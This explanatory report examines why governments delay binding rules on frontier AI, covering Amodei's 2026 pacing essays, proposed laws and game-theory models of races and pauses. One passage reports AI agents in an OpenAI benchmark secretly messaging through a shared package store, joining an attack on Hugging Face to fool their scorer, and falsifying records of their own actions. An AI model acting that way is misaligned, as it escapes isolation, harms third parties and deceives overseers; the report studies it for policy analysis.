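# Why governments may delay regulating frontier AI when AI companies themselves ask for restraint

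## What AI companies have asked for, and what regulation would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the companies that build them. The four biggest US companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, from writing software to explaining a blood test, so its builders cannot list its uses in advance. This makes it awkward to regulate, because an inspector cannot test it against one agreed purpose, as they can with a car's brakes. For example, a model that helps a hospital find the weak points in its computer network can help an intruder find the same ones.

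In September 2026 leaders of all four companies publicly backed slowing frontier AI development, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked governments to help. The US government answered with a voluntary accord. Congress has passed no law that would bind the companies to what Amodei proposed, and some governments elsewhere have done more than others. The companies asked for several different things, a few of which need no law, so it is somewhat less surprising that governments have held back from regulating an industry whose own leaders ask for restraint.

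### Kinds of rule, from light to heavy

Transparency rules are the lightest form of regulation. They require a company to publish how it manages the risks of its models and to report serious incidents, but leave it free to build and sell what it likes. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, is mostly a transparency law.

Testing and audit rules require an outsider to examine the model or the company's safety practices. Illinois will require independent audits for frontier models from January 2028, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a think tank report. How strict such a rule is depends on what happens after a bad result. If the company only has to publish the result, the rule is a better-informed form of transparency, but if an agency can forbid the release, it is close to licensing, under which a company may not train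 or release a model above some level until an agency agrees.

Limits on pace slow the improvement of AI capabilities across the industry without stopping development. A regulator could cap the computation that companies use for research into new capabilities, or it could hold back any model that crosses a set level of capability until its safeguards match its capabilities. The technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei suggested both methods in September and by November preferred the second, because it rewards a company for making its models safer. A moratorium, or pause, is stricter because it halts a whole class of development for a fixed time or until developers meet some condition.

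These rules are ordered by how much each restricts a company, not by how hard each is for a government to write. A moratorium can be written in one sentence, though enforcing it is harder. A capability threshold requires an agreed way to measure capability, staff who can measure it, and access to the company's unreleased models.

### Requests before September 2026

The first well-known call for restraint came mostly from outside the leading companies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Elon Musk signed it, but Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Amodei did not.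 No government imposed a moratorium, and that July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

Company leaders testifying in the US Senate the same year asked for regulation but not for a pause. In May 2023 Altman told a Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capability, with the power to revoke licenses. He also proposed safety standards and independent audits. In July Amodei asked the same subcommittee for a testing and auditing regime for new and more powerful models. Congress did not create the agency Altman proposed.

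Amodei still thinks the 2023 pause would have been a bad idea. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that the question then was what anyone would do with the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, so researchers could have learned little from them about the dangerous systems to come. In other writing before September 2026, Amodei called even a substantial slowdown untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on and nobody could make them stop. Officials who give that reason today are repeating an argument that one of the main people now asking for restraint used to make.

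By June 2026 the requests had become more urgent. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he also proposed that President Trump's executive order on AI go further and require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

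*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, appeared a month later. The signatories wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow down together. They asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would require. The request leaves open whether a slowdown should happen. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the statement, according to the Center for American Progress.

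### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 did ask for restraint, and it gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. This is called recursive self-improvement, and Amodei fears it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second reason is an event at OpenAI.

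On 8 July 2026 OpenAI started a round of tests on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether AI agents (models that work through many steps with software tools) can exploit security flaws. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how some of them, usually ones whose tasks happened to be impossible, found a way to leave messages in a shared store of software packages. Roughly 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be attacking mainly to find information that would help them trick the automated scorer into passing them. Agents also worked out how to falsify records of their own actions, and had falsified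 small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. OpenAI says parts of Hugging Face's production systems were compromised on 11–13 July. It detected suspicious activity on 19 July, informed Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

Amodei acknowledges that the swarm did little lasting damage, but personally worries that in six to twelve months, one with the same disposition and greater capabilities might take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. METR's findings are good evidence for that disposition, meaning that many agents can coordinate on a goal nobody gave them and continue an attack despite recognizing that it is outside their task. The findings don't establish the timetable, which depends on how fast capabilities grow and how much better companies get at containment.

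The plan in the essay has three steps, which Amodei says need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that outsiders can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this at once, alone, and called on governments to require it of the others.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
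3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and as far as anyone can verify compliance.

In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) quotes Amodei's concession that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states, since a longer slowdown would let Chinese projects pull ahead. Amodei thus acknowledges the main security argument against granting his request in full, and how much of a slowdown he is asking for depends on the size of the lead, which people disagree about.

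The endorsements came within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. He had signed the 2023 letter but, as Berkowitz observes, had stayed out of the industry's later calls for a slowdown. Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" and that the details "need working through". Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and was the only one of the three to add a promise. *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) reports that he called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. None of these replies named a law, a rate of progress or a date, so a government that wanted to enact what the four companies had jointly asked for would have had little to put in a bill.

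Critics question both the motives and the mechanism. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, and points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In a companion note, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf criticizes the idea of embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

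METR's work at OpenAI lends Karpf some support. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days on site. OpenAI defined the dates they could examine and could redact anything non-public. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report, and it praises OpenAI for sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts, so voluntary access clearly produced a lot. But the investigators also say they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, a risk bank examiners don't face because they don't need a bank's goodwill to return. The investigators say this worry influenced judgment calls in the drafting, though they stand by their findings.

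### Five principles for a law

Amodei's follow-up, which came out on 30 November 2026, moves from coordination toward legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes five elements for a law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

1. Risk assessment. A company would assess a new frontier model each time it begins to train one or to use one internally. It would disclose serious incidents, and share sensitive details with independent evaluators or regulators.
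2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or third parties that they license, would test models for biological, cybersecurity, loss-of-control and other national security risks. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use, under a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.
3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company would have to give them roughly the access an employee has.
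4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement. One version is a waiting period, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models.
5. Pacing. The law would moderate the rate at which capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The list starts with transparency and ends with limits on pace. Its most demanding part, which is easy to miss, is the power to block training. Parekh points out that this power, combined with capability thresholds, is close to requiring a license to train, because an agency could stop a model before it is trained if its safeguards did not match its expected abilities. Altman had asked for licensing in 2023, but the November proposal goes further by covering models that are never released to customers.

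Two further positions affect who might support such a law. The first is on preemption, in which a federal law overrides or blocks state laws on the same matter. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. The second is that a company that complies with the law should still be liable in court for harm it causes through lack of reasonable care. A firm that wanted regulation chiefly to protect itself would be unlikely to ask for either, which counts somewhat against the most cynical reading of the proposal. It does not rule that reading out, because heavy testing duties can still burden a company's rivals more than the company itself.

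Alongside the domestic rules, Amodei proposes strong export controls on chips, blocks on remote access to data centers and tighter security around the models, so that the US would lose less of its lead over China by slowing down.

OpenAI published its own essay the same day. According to Parekh, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, use it to call for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which would rise only as safeguards prove effective. They name no government role or means of enforcement. The two companies that speak most about pacing therefore disagree on whether the state should run it.

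### Four requests, and what each asks of a government

It is easy to hear all of this as one message, "regulate us". At least four messages are in it.

Companies that ask to be regulated are asking for duties backed by penalties, which require a statute, an agency and people competent to staff it. These duties include mandatory testing, risk assessments and compulsory embedded evaluators. Stanton quotes Amodei as wanting compulsion because "the defection of one company" is enough to put the public at risk, even if most companies behave safely.

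Asking for permission to coordinate with competitors is nearly the opposite of asking for regulation, because the companies want the government to refrain from using a power it already has, perhaps through an exemption or a promise not to sue. Antitrust law generally forbids rival firms to agree to limit their output, and an agreement to release or train models more slowly could look like that. The Center for American Progress quotes Anthropic's wish for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", and "lawful" refers to this obstacle. A government could grant the permission without imposing any duties. It might also refuse for good reasons, since it would be letting the largest firms in a market agree on how fast to compete.

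A company that promises to slow down on its own asks nothing of the state, except possibly help in checking that it keeps its word. Anthropic's November steps, including a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research on future ones, are promises of this kind, as are most of the commitments in the White House accord. Berkowitz reports that David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. Sacks said that a refusal would expose their plea as "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the industry or some of its firms at the public's expense.

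Sacks's dare is a weaker test of sincerity than it sounds. A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first because, as the 1,386 employees said, a company that slows down alone loses ground to the rest. A refusal would therefore fit a sincere company about as well as a cynical one. The dare can still measure how much a company will give up for its stated belief, which is worth knowing.

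Of the four requests, a slowdown by everyone requires the most from a government, and it is the only one that requires foreign governments to act. The government has to bind all domestic companies, including any that object, and address foreign ones. It also needs verification, meaning a way to check that companies and states follow the rule, and it has to judge how much of any lead the country can safely give up.

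### What counts as delay

Delay means that a government has not imposed binding duties after someone has made a credible request or proposal for them. A duty is binding if the state can enforce it, so even a useful voluntary accord does not end a delay. A proposal is credible if it specifies the duty and who would bear it, and if it comes from people who know the technology or have some power to legislate. One borderline case is the Trump administration's unpublished framework for new models. It is officially voluntary, but the Center for American Progress describes it as a secret "de facto licensing system", which would make it a duty in practice though not in law.

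The length of a delay depends on which request it is measured from. Requests for licensing and testing in the United States date from 2023, more than three years ago. The request for a legal limit on pace dates from September 2026 at the earliest, less than three months ago, which is a short time for any legislature.

People have offered five main explanations:

- Security rivalry: a government fears that binding rules at home would let a rival state catch up, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did in September when he said, in words that the Center for American Progress quotes, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."
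- Regulatory complexity: lawmakers struggle to write rules for a technology that keeps changing, and an essay in Lawfare warns that the definitions in today's bills may not capture tomorrow's models.
- Distrust of the companies' motives: officials suspect that firms which ask for regulation want rules that would protect their own position.
- Economic interest: governments do not want to put at risk the investment, growth and stock market wealth that AI brings.
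- Ordinary legislative slowness: parliaments take years over most subjects, and AI gets no special treatment.

Rivalry, complexity and ordinary slowness can all cause delay at once, but they should produce different patterns. Rivalry is a reason to refuse a limit on pace, but little reason to refuse incident reporting, which takes a company almost no time. Complexity should delay capability thresholds more than disclosure rules. Ordinary slowness should delay everything, including laws that nobody opposes. The particular rules a government has delayed are therefore better evidence of its reasons than the delay alone.

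Delay can be reasonable. A government may expect to learn soon how to write a good rule, or the proposed rule may do more harm than the risk it addresses. If Amodei is right that a pause in 2023 would have given people time they could not use, then the governments that ignored that year's open letter made the right decision, whatever their reasons. The same essay also gives a reason not to wait now. If a swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage within six to twelve months, a legislature that takes two years to pass a sound law will pass it too late.

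## Formal models: when a rational government would hold back

Economists and game theorists have tried to work out when delay is reasonable. They specify what each player wants, can do and knows, then calculate which choice serves it best. In some models, a state hesitates to restrain its own companies because another state may not restrain its own. In others, a government hesitates because it expects to know more later. These two reasons justify delaying different things, though they are easily lumped together.

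### A race in which precautions cost speed

Much later work on AI races draws on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

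The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a team that reduces its safety slightly is a little more likely to win, but it also takes a little more risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when safety equals μ/(e × n), where e is the teams' enmity and n is the number of teams. With two fully hostile teams and μ = 1.5, each chooses a safety level of 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25%. With five teams, the risk is 70%. With two teams and half the enmity, the risk is zero.

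Surprisingly, more information raises the risk in this model. If each of the two hostile teams learns its own capability, the risk rises from 25% to 50%, because a team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks. If both teams know both capabilities, the risk is about 52%, because a leader that sees a close rival behind it cuts safety to stay in front. This is a reason to be somewhat cautious about publishing how close two countries are in capability. But the teams in this model cannot make agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

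The model also has no case in which a disaster is worse than a hated rival's victory. A government that thinks AI could kill most of its citizens would presumably consider the disaster worse.

### Pause or race

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, remove that limit. They model two states competing to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. Each state either pauses, which is perfectly safe, or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. The 15% is a judgment based on surveys of AI researchers. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 call for a pause. Four quantities determine what the states do:

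- the capability gap, or how far the leader is ahead of the laggard
- the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
- the cost of losing control of the AI, C, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1
- technological uncertainty, which in the equations makes a given lead count for less

These quantities determine which of four situations the states are in. In "Preemption", both race. In "Safe Harmony", both pause without needing a promise from the other. In "Trust", each state does whatever it expects the other to do. In "Subversion", the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

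Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would be better off if both held back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the other does. The Trust situation is what game theorists call a trust game or stag hunt. Both players again prefer mutual restraint, but this time neither wants to break it, so it can fail only if one fears that the other will go ahead.

A simplified example shows how one situation turns into another. Two equally capable states can each pause or race. Winning is worth 1 and losing 0. Each state that races adds an independent 15% chance of a catastrophe, which leaves no winner and gives both states a payoff of −C. Without a catastrophe, each state is equally likely to win if both pause or both race, and a state that races alone wins 90% of the time. The table gives the expected payoff to one state.

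| This state's choice | The rival pauses | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | 0.085 − 0.15C |
| Race | 0.765 − 0.15C | 0.361 − 0.2775C |

If the rival pauses, a state that races has an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe and, if it does, a 90% chance of winning, so its overall chance of winning is 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765. It also has a 15% chance of losing C. Racing beats the safe payoff of 0.5 only if 0.765 − 0.15C is greater than 0.5, which means that C is below about 1.77.

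If the rival races, a state that joins in faces two sources of danger. Both avoid catastrophe with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, and the state wins half of those cases, which is worth about 0.361. The chance of catastrophe is the remaining 0.2775. Pausing instead gives it a 10% chance of winning if the rival's project doesn't fail, worth 0.085, and a 15% chance of catastrophe. Racing is the better reply if 0.276 is more than 0.1275C, so C must be below about 2.17. This gives three regimes:

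- If C is below 1.77, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state races whatever the other does, although both would prefer a mutual pause.
- If C is between 1.77 and 2.17, it is a trust game. Each state copies what it expects the other to do.
- If C is above 2.17, there is harmony. Each state pauses even if the other races, because joining in would add more danger than it is worth.

For harmony, a catastrophe need only be about twice as far below losing as losing is below winning, which seems a low threshold for an event that might end civilization. But the result depends heavily on the assumed 15% risk that each racer adds. If each adds 1% instead, the thresholds rise to about 39.1 and 39.5. An official who thinks a catastrophe would be dreadful but improbable can therefore still conclude that racing is rational. The assumed 90% chance that a lone racer wins matters too. If it were only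 60%, both thresholds would fall below 0.2, so states can agree much more easily to a slowdown that barely reduces their chance of winning than to one that makes a rival's win very likely.

The result also depends heavily on whether a second racer adds to the danger, as it does in the illustration. Roussel and colleagues assume that only the winner's AI can cause the catastrophe, so a state that joins a race adds much less risk. For two equal states with low uncertainty and a winner who takes everything, their formulas produce a trust game when C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, a far wider range than the illustration's 1.77 to 2.17. A state that puts C, the harm from a catastrophe, at 5 would pause regardless in the illustration, but in their model it would pause only if it trusted its rival to do the same. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is some evidence that each racer adds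 to the danger, since it did damage outside the company before anyone had won the race, though the damage was far short of a catastrophe.

### Why the kind of game matters for policy

In a prisoner's dilemma, a state that proves it has paused gives its rival no reason to pause, because the rival's best reply is to race anyway. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing or a credible threat to resume as soon as the other side cheats. Verification therefore helps only if detected cheating triggers a response that harms the cheater. In a trust game, proof of a pause can be enough, because it calms the rival's fears. If one state pauses visibly and cannot quickly reverse course, the other's best reply is to pause too.

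Unilateral restraint therefore looks foolish in a prisoner's dilemma, risky in a trust game and sensible in harmony. A clear leader may also have reason to pause alone. Suppose the leader in the model by Roussel and colleagues is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time if both states pause. With the same low uncertainty and winner-takes-all stakes, their formulas imply that it should pause even against a racing laggard once C passes about 1.4, because it would still win about 62% of the time. The laggard would keep racing until C reached about 3.6, so between those values the leader's interest lies in pausing alone. A state with a large lead gives up less by pausing, which is why Amodei ties the length of any slowdown to the size of the lead.

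Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly believe losing control of AI would do great harm, and that this would make a stable moratorium more likely. They cite expert statements, opinion polls and official actions since 2023, including President Biden's executive order on AI. This is fairly weak evidence about whether governments fear a catastrophe more than losing the AI race. President Trump has revoked the order, and a government can set up a safety institute while still caring more about winning than about safety.

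### How long an agreement could last

In the models so far, each state chooses only once. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long two rivals could keep a pause going, starting with a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's techniques, a process called diffusion. In the baseline, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less to copy as it draws closer, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. A leader could therefore pause alone for up to twice its raw lead without losing its lead. Without diffusion, a follower that had kept pace through its own research would catch up in six months.

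Now suppose both countries agree to stop improving their models for 36 months while continuing safety research. The visible gap between them stays the same. But both keep installing computing power, which doubles every six months in the baseline, so a country that cheats later has more chips to use. A follower that secretly resumed work at the start would need 12 months to reach the leader. After a year of compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The later the cheating starts, the less time the leader has to notice and respond.

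Gan then asks whether inspections could remove the incentive to cheat at a burden both countries would accept. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a mutual race 1.0, successful cheating 3.2, and waiting while the other cheats 0.6. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. If a country that detects cheating in time restarts its own program, both return to the race and get 1.0 each. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. That chance would deter a government that weighs these payoffs, but one that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

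As the time to respond shrinks, inspections must find cheating faster to keep the same chance of detection, which raises their cost. Neither country will accept a cost above 1.5, its gain from restraint over racing. At the assumed cost, inspections stay within that limit only while the follower needs at least 6.9 months to catch up, which holds until month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, the countries can sustain a pause until month 31.8. After that the game no longer applies, because the scheduled restart would come before a cheating country could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the two countries cannot sustain an agreement even at the start.

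None of these months is a forecast, because the inputs are assumptions. The six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan states that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. Small changes to the inputs move the date substantially. If computing power doubles every three months, an agreement is supportable only until month 10.9. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, the agreement cannot start at the baseline monitoring cost. In the baseline, a follower that secretly overtakes the paused leader still finishes second after the leader restarts on schedule, so the date matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

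Greater fear of catastrophe leads to harmony in the illustration above, but it can also undermine an agreement that rests on the threat of resuming the race. The payoffs above assume milder risks than the scenario from which Gan takes the rest of the numbers, where an all-out race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that level of risk, a country that caught its rival cheating early in the pause would rather keep waiting than restart the race, so its threat to restart is not credible. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, and an agreement becomes supportable at month 6.1, but only until month 10.4.

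The mechanism is more believable than the dates. If capability stays fixed while computing power grows, a breakout becomes faster, so an agreement needs either better monitoring over time or a limit on computing power. How well inspectors could detect a secret training run is a technical question, and the size of the lead has to be measured.

### Domestic rules that raise the global risk

Gan also finds that slowing the leader can raise the total risk of catastrophe, whereas the rivalry argument is usually about who wins. One rule he tests slows the leader's development whenever its monthly risk would exceed a cap. Another makes companies do their research with models from some months earlier, much like the waiting period in Amodei's November principles, though Anthropic's own wait is far shorter. With no rival, the cap lowers the leader's catastrophe risk from 75% to 65%, and the waiting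 period lowers it to 68%. With a follower racing, the cap raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, and the waiting period raises it to 87%.

Both rules delay the leader mainly near the end of development, when its models are most dangerous. This gives the follower time to catch up, leaving the world with two very capable and dangerous projects instead of one. A rule that spreads the delay across development does much better. If the leader puts 5% of its computing power into capability research throughout, instead of 50%, and 25% into safety, the global risk falls to 41%.

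The increase depends on an assumption about how the danger ends. In the baseline, it ends for everyone as soon as one country completes its development, perhaps because the winner can defend the world against the other's AI. If each country's project instead stays dangerous until that project is complete, the race carries a 99% risk, which the cap leaves unchanged and the research rule lowers to 97%. The finding is a good reason to check when a proposed rule would bind, but not to reject pacing in general. A disclosure rule that barely slows anyone would not trigger this mechanism.

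### The dilemma of control

Even a government with no foreign rival might want to wait. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to control while nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, people and firms have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

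Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, see a version of it in AI. Their example of acting too early is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law on home taping that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. They add that regulation tends to be harder to change than people expect, so a government that starts badly may struggle to correct its course.

Economists analyze such choices using option value, the value of keeping a decision open until more information arrives. A step that is hard to undo gives up this value, so it needs a larger benefit to justify it than a reversible step would. This argument can support either waiting to regulate AI or regulating it early. A statute may be hard to repeal, which favors waiting. But a released model may be impossible to recall, and an industry that depends on it may be hard to rebuild, which favors delaying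 the technology and so requires the government to act early.

### What a year's wait is worth

In another example, a rule costs 10 and completely prevents the harm from a technology that is dangerous with probability 0.2. If the government waits a year, it will learn for certain whether the technology is dangerous and will impose the rule only if it is. But if the technology is dangerous, there is a probability q that it causes an irreversible loss of 200 during that year, after which the rule would be pointless.

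Regulating now costs 10. Waiting costs nothing in the 80% of cases where the technology turns out to be harmless. In the other 20%, the government suffers a loss of 200 during the year with probability q, and otherwise pays 10 for the rule at the end of it. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 0.2 × (200q + 10(1 − q)), or 2 + 38q, which is less than 10 only if q is below about 0.21.

If the government learns nothing during the year, waiting never lowers its expected cost. It faces the same decision twelve months later and bears the cost of the rule then, after running the risk in the meantime, so its expected cost is 10 + 38q. If there is an even chance that the question is settled during the year, the break-even value of q halves to about 0.105. A government that justifies delay by saying it needs more information should therefore be able to say who is gathering it.

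The cost of the rule matters just as much. Waiting is cheaper when q is below about 0.71 if the rule costs 30, but only when q is below about 0.02 if it costs 1. The same uncertainty can therefore justify a long wait before a costly rule such as a moratorium and almost no wait before a low-cost one such as incident reporting. A larger possible loss also shortens the wait. If the loss is 2,000 and the rule again costs 10, the break-even value of q is about 0.02.

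Much of the disagreement about AI regulation can be expressed as a disagreement about q. Amodei's fear of a more capable swarm of agents implies that q is no longer negligible. His view of the pause proposed in 2023 is mostly that people would have learned little from it, though that pause would have delayed AI development rather than regulation.

### How society learns about the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, build a fuller model of waiting, in which adoption of the technology is delayed rather than its regulation. Many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one look less likely, so the best plan is to start with the sectors where the potential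 damage is smallest and expand adoption as confidence grows.

In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous and, if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the adopting sectors cannot switch back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. Twenty years without a disaster would lower the chance that the technology is disastrous to about 8%, and forty years would lower it to about 3%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

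Acemoglu and Lensman reach the counterintuitive result that a better technology should spread more slowly. They assume that damage grows with the technology's capability, so faster growth also means a bigger disaster. And when most of the benefit lies in a distant and much richer future, a few years' delay sacrifices relatively little. If the damage is small compared with the technology's output, the result reverses and faster growth justifies faster adoption.

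Private firms bear only part of the damage, so in this model they adopt too early. Taxes that differ by sector can correct this, and so can a temporary ban on the new technology in the most dangerous sectors. A government that wants society to wait must therefore regulate now. The value of learning is a reason to delay deployment, and an official who cites it as a reason to leave companies alone is confusing that with delaying regulation. The model has no foreign rival, however, so it omits the risks to a country that took 60 years to adopt AI while its neighbor took ten.

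In that model, the government learns about harms simply as time passes. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms show up only when people use the technology, so slowing adoption also slows learning. Suppose that adopting AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, but that there is a 35% chance it is harmful and causes damage of 4 per period. Over one period, adoption has an expected loss of 0.4. But if adoption reveals whether AI is harmful and the government can reverse it, there is a 65% chance of a benefit of 1 in the next period. Discounted by 10%, that is worth 0.585, which is more than the expected loss, so adoption is worthwhile.

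The case for caution is much stronger if adoption is irreversible, though Gans shows that a limited trial can still be worthwhile. The argument for learning from release depends on whether society can survive and reverse the first visible harm. It is quite persuasive for misinformation or disruption at work, which are among the harms Gans has in mind, but much less so for a loss of control that nobody could undo. Developers can also learn about some dangers before release, as OpenAI's July tests showed, though those tests harmed another company.

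*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in a model where a company can discover dangers by scaling up its technology or by letting time pass. The company cannot scale back down. It may also care less about the harm than society does, or gain more from success. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the company knows or wants, so it looks for the policy with the best worst-case result.

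An adaptive speed limit provides that guarantee. It caps how far the technology can scale in each period and adjusts the cap as new evidence arrives. The company can still go slower. If it does so because it has privately learned something alarming, society also benefits, so the regulator shouldn't penalize or reward speeds below the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only such policy that a regulator would never later want to replace with a better one. This matters for a legislature because it cannot bind its successors.

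This is probably the best theoretical support for pacing as opposed to a pause, since it calls for a rate that changes with evidence instead of a permanent halt. But the regulator would have to measure the scale of the technology and work out the socially best path, which is a demanding task. This model also leaves out rivalry, as before, so a speed limit that is ideal for one society could still be too slow for a country in a prisoner's dilemma.

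### Preparing without yet restricting

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, want governments to keep some of the benefits of waiting by avoiding heavy rules for now, while spending very freely on the ability to regulate well later. They assume that transformative AI, which they compare in scale to the industrial revolution, may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what form its risks will take, and that a technology with major military uses will need some oversight. Their argument depends most on a fourth assumption, that a competent institution takes years to build, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will be too late.

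Their program includes reporting and transparency duties, audits, whistleblower protections, government testing of models, and legal definitions that an agency can update. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. The program would mainly take government money and effort rather than reduce innovation.

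In the one-year example, these measures make it more likely that the government learns something by waiting, and they make a later rule easier and quicker to impose. They do little to reduce q, the chance of irreversible harm in the meantime. Winter and Bullock accept that stronger regulation could become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. Their strategy is a good response to uncertainty about a danger still some years away, but a weaker one if the next twelve months are decisive.

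The amount of preparation needed may also grow over time. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of automating work is falling much faster than the cost of checking it, so a regulator that merely waits could understand less of what it oversees each year. Preparing therefore needs to mean hiring people and running tests. A government that delays both restrictions and preparation can't use option value to justify the delay, because it is doing nothing to keep its options open.

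### Weak rules that make products less safe

Another argument for delay is that a poor rule can be worse than none. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a case in which one company builds a general-purpose AI system, a specialist adapts it, for example for use in medicine, and the two share the revenue. The builder first decides how much to invest in safety, and the specialist then adds to that investment.

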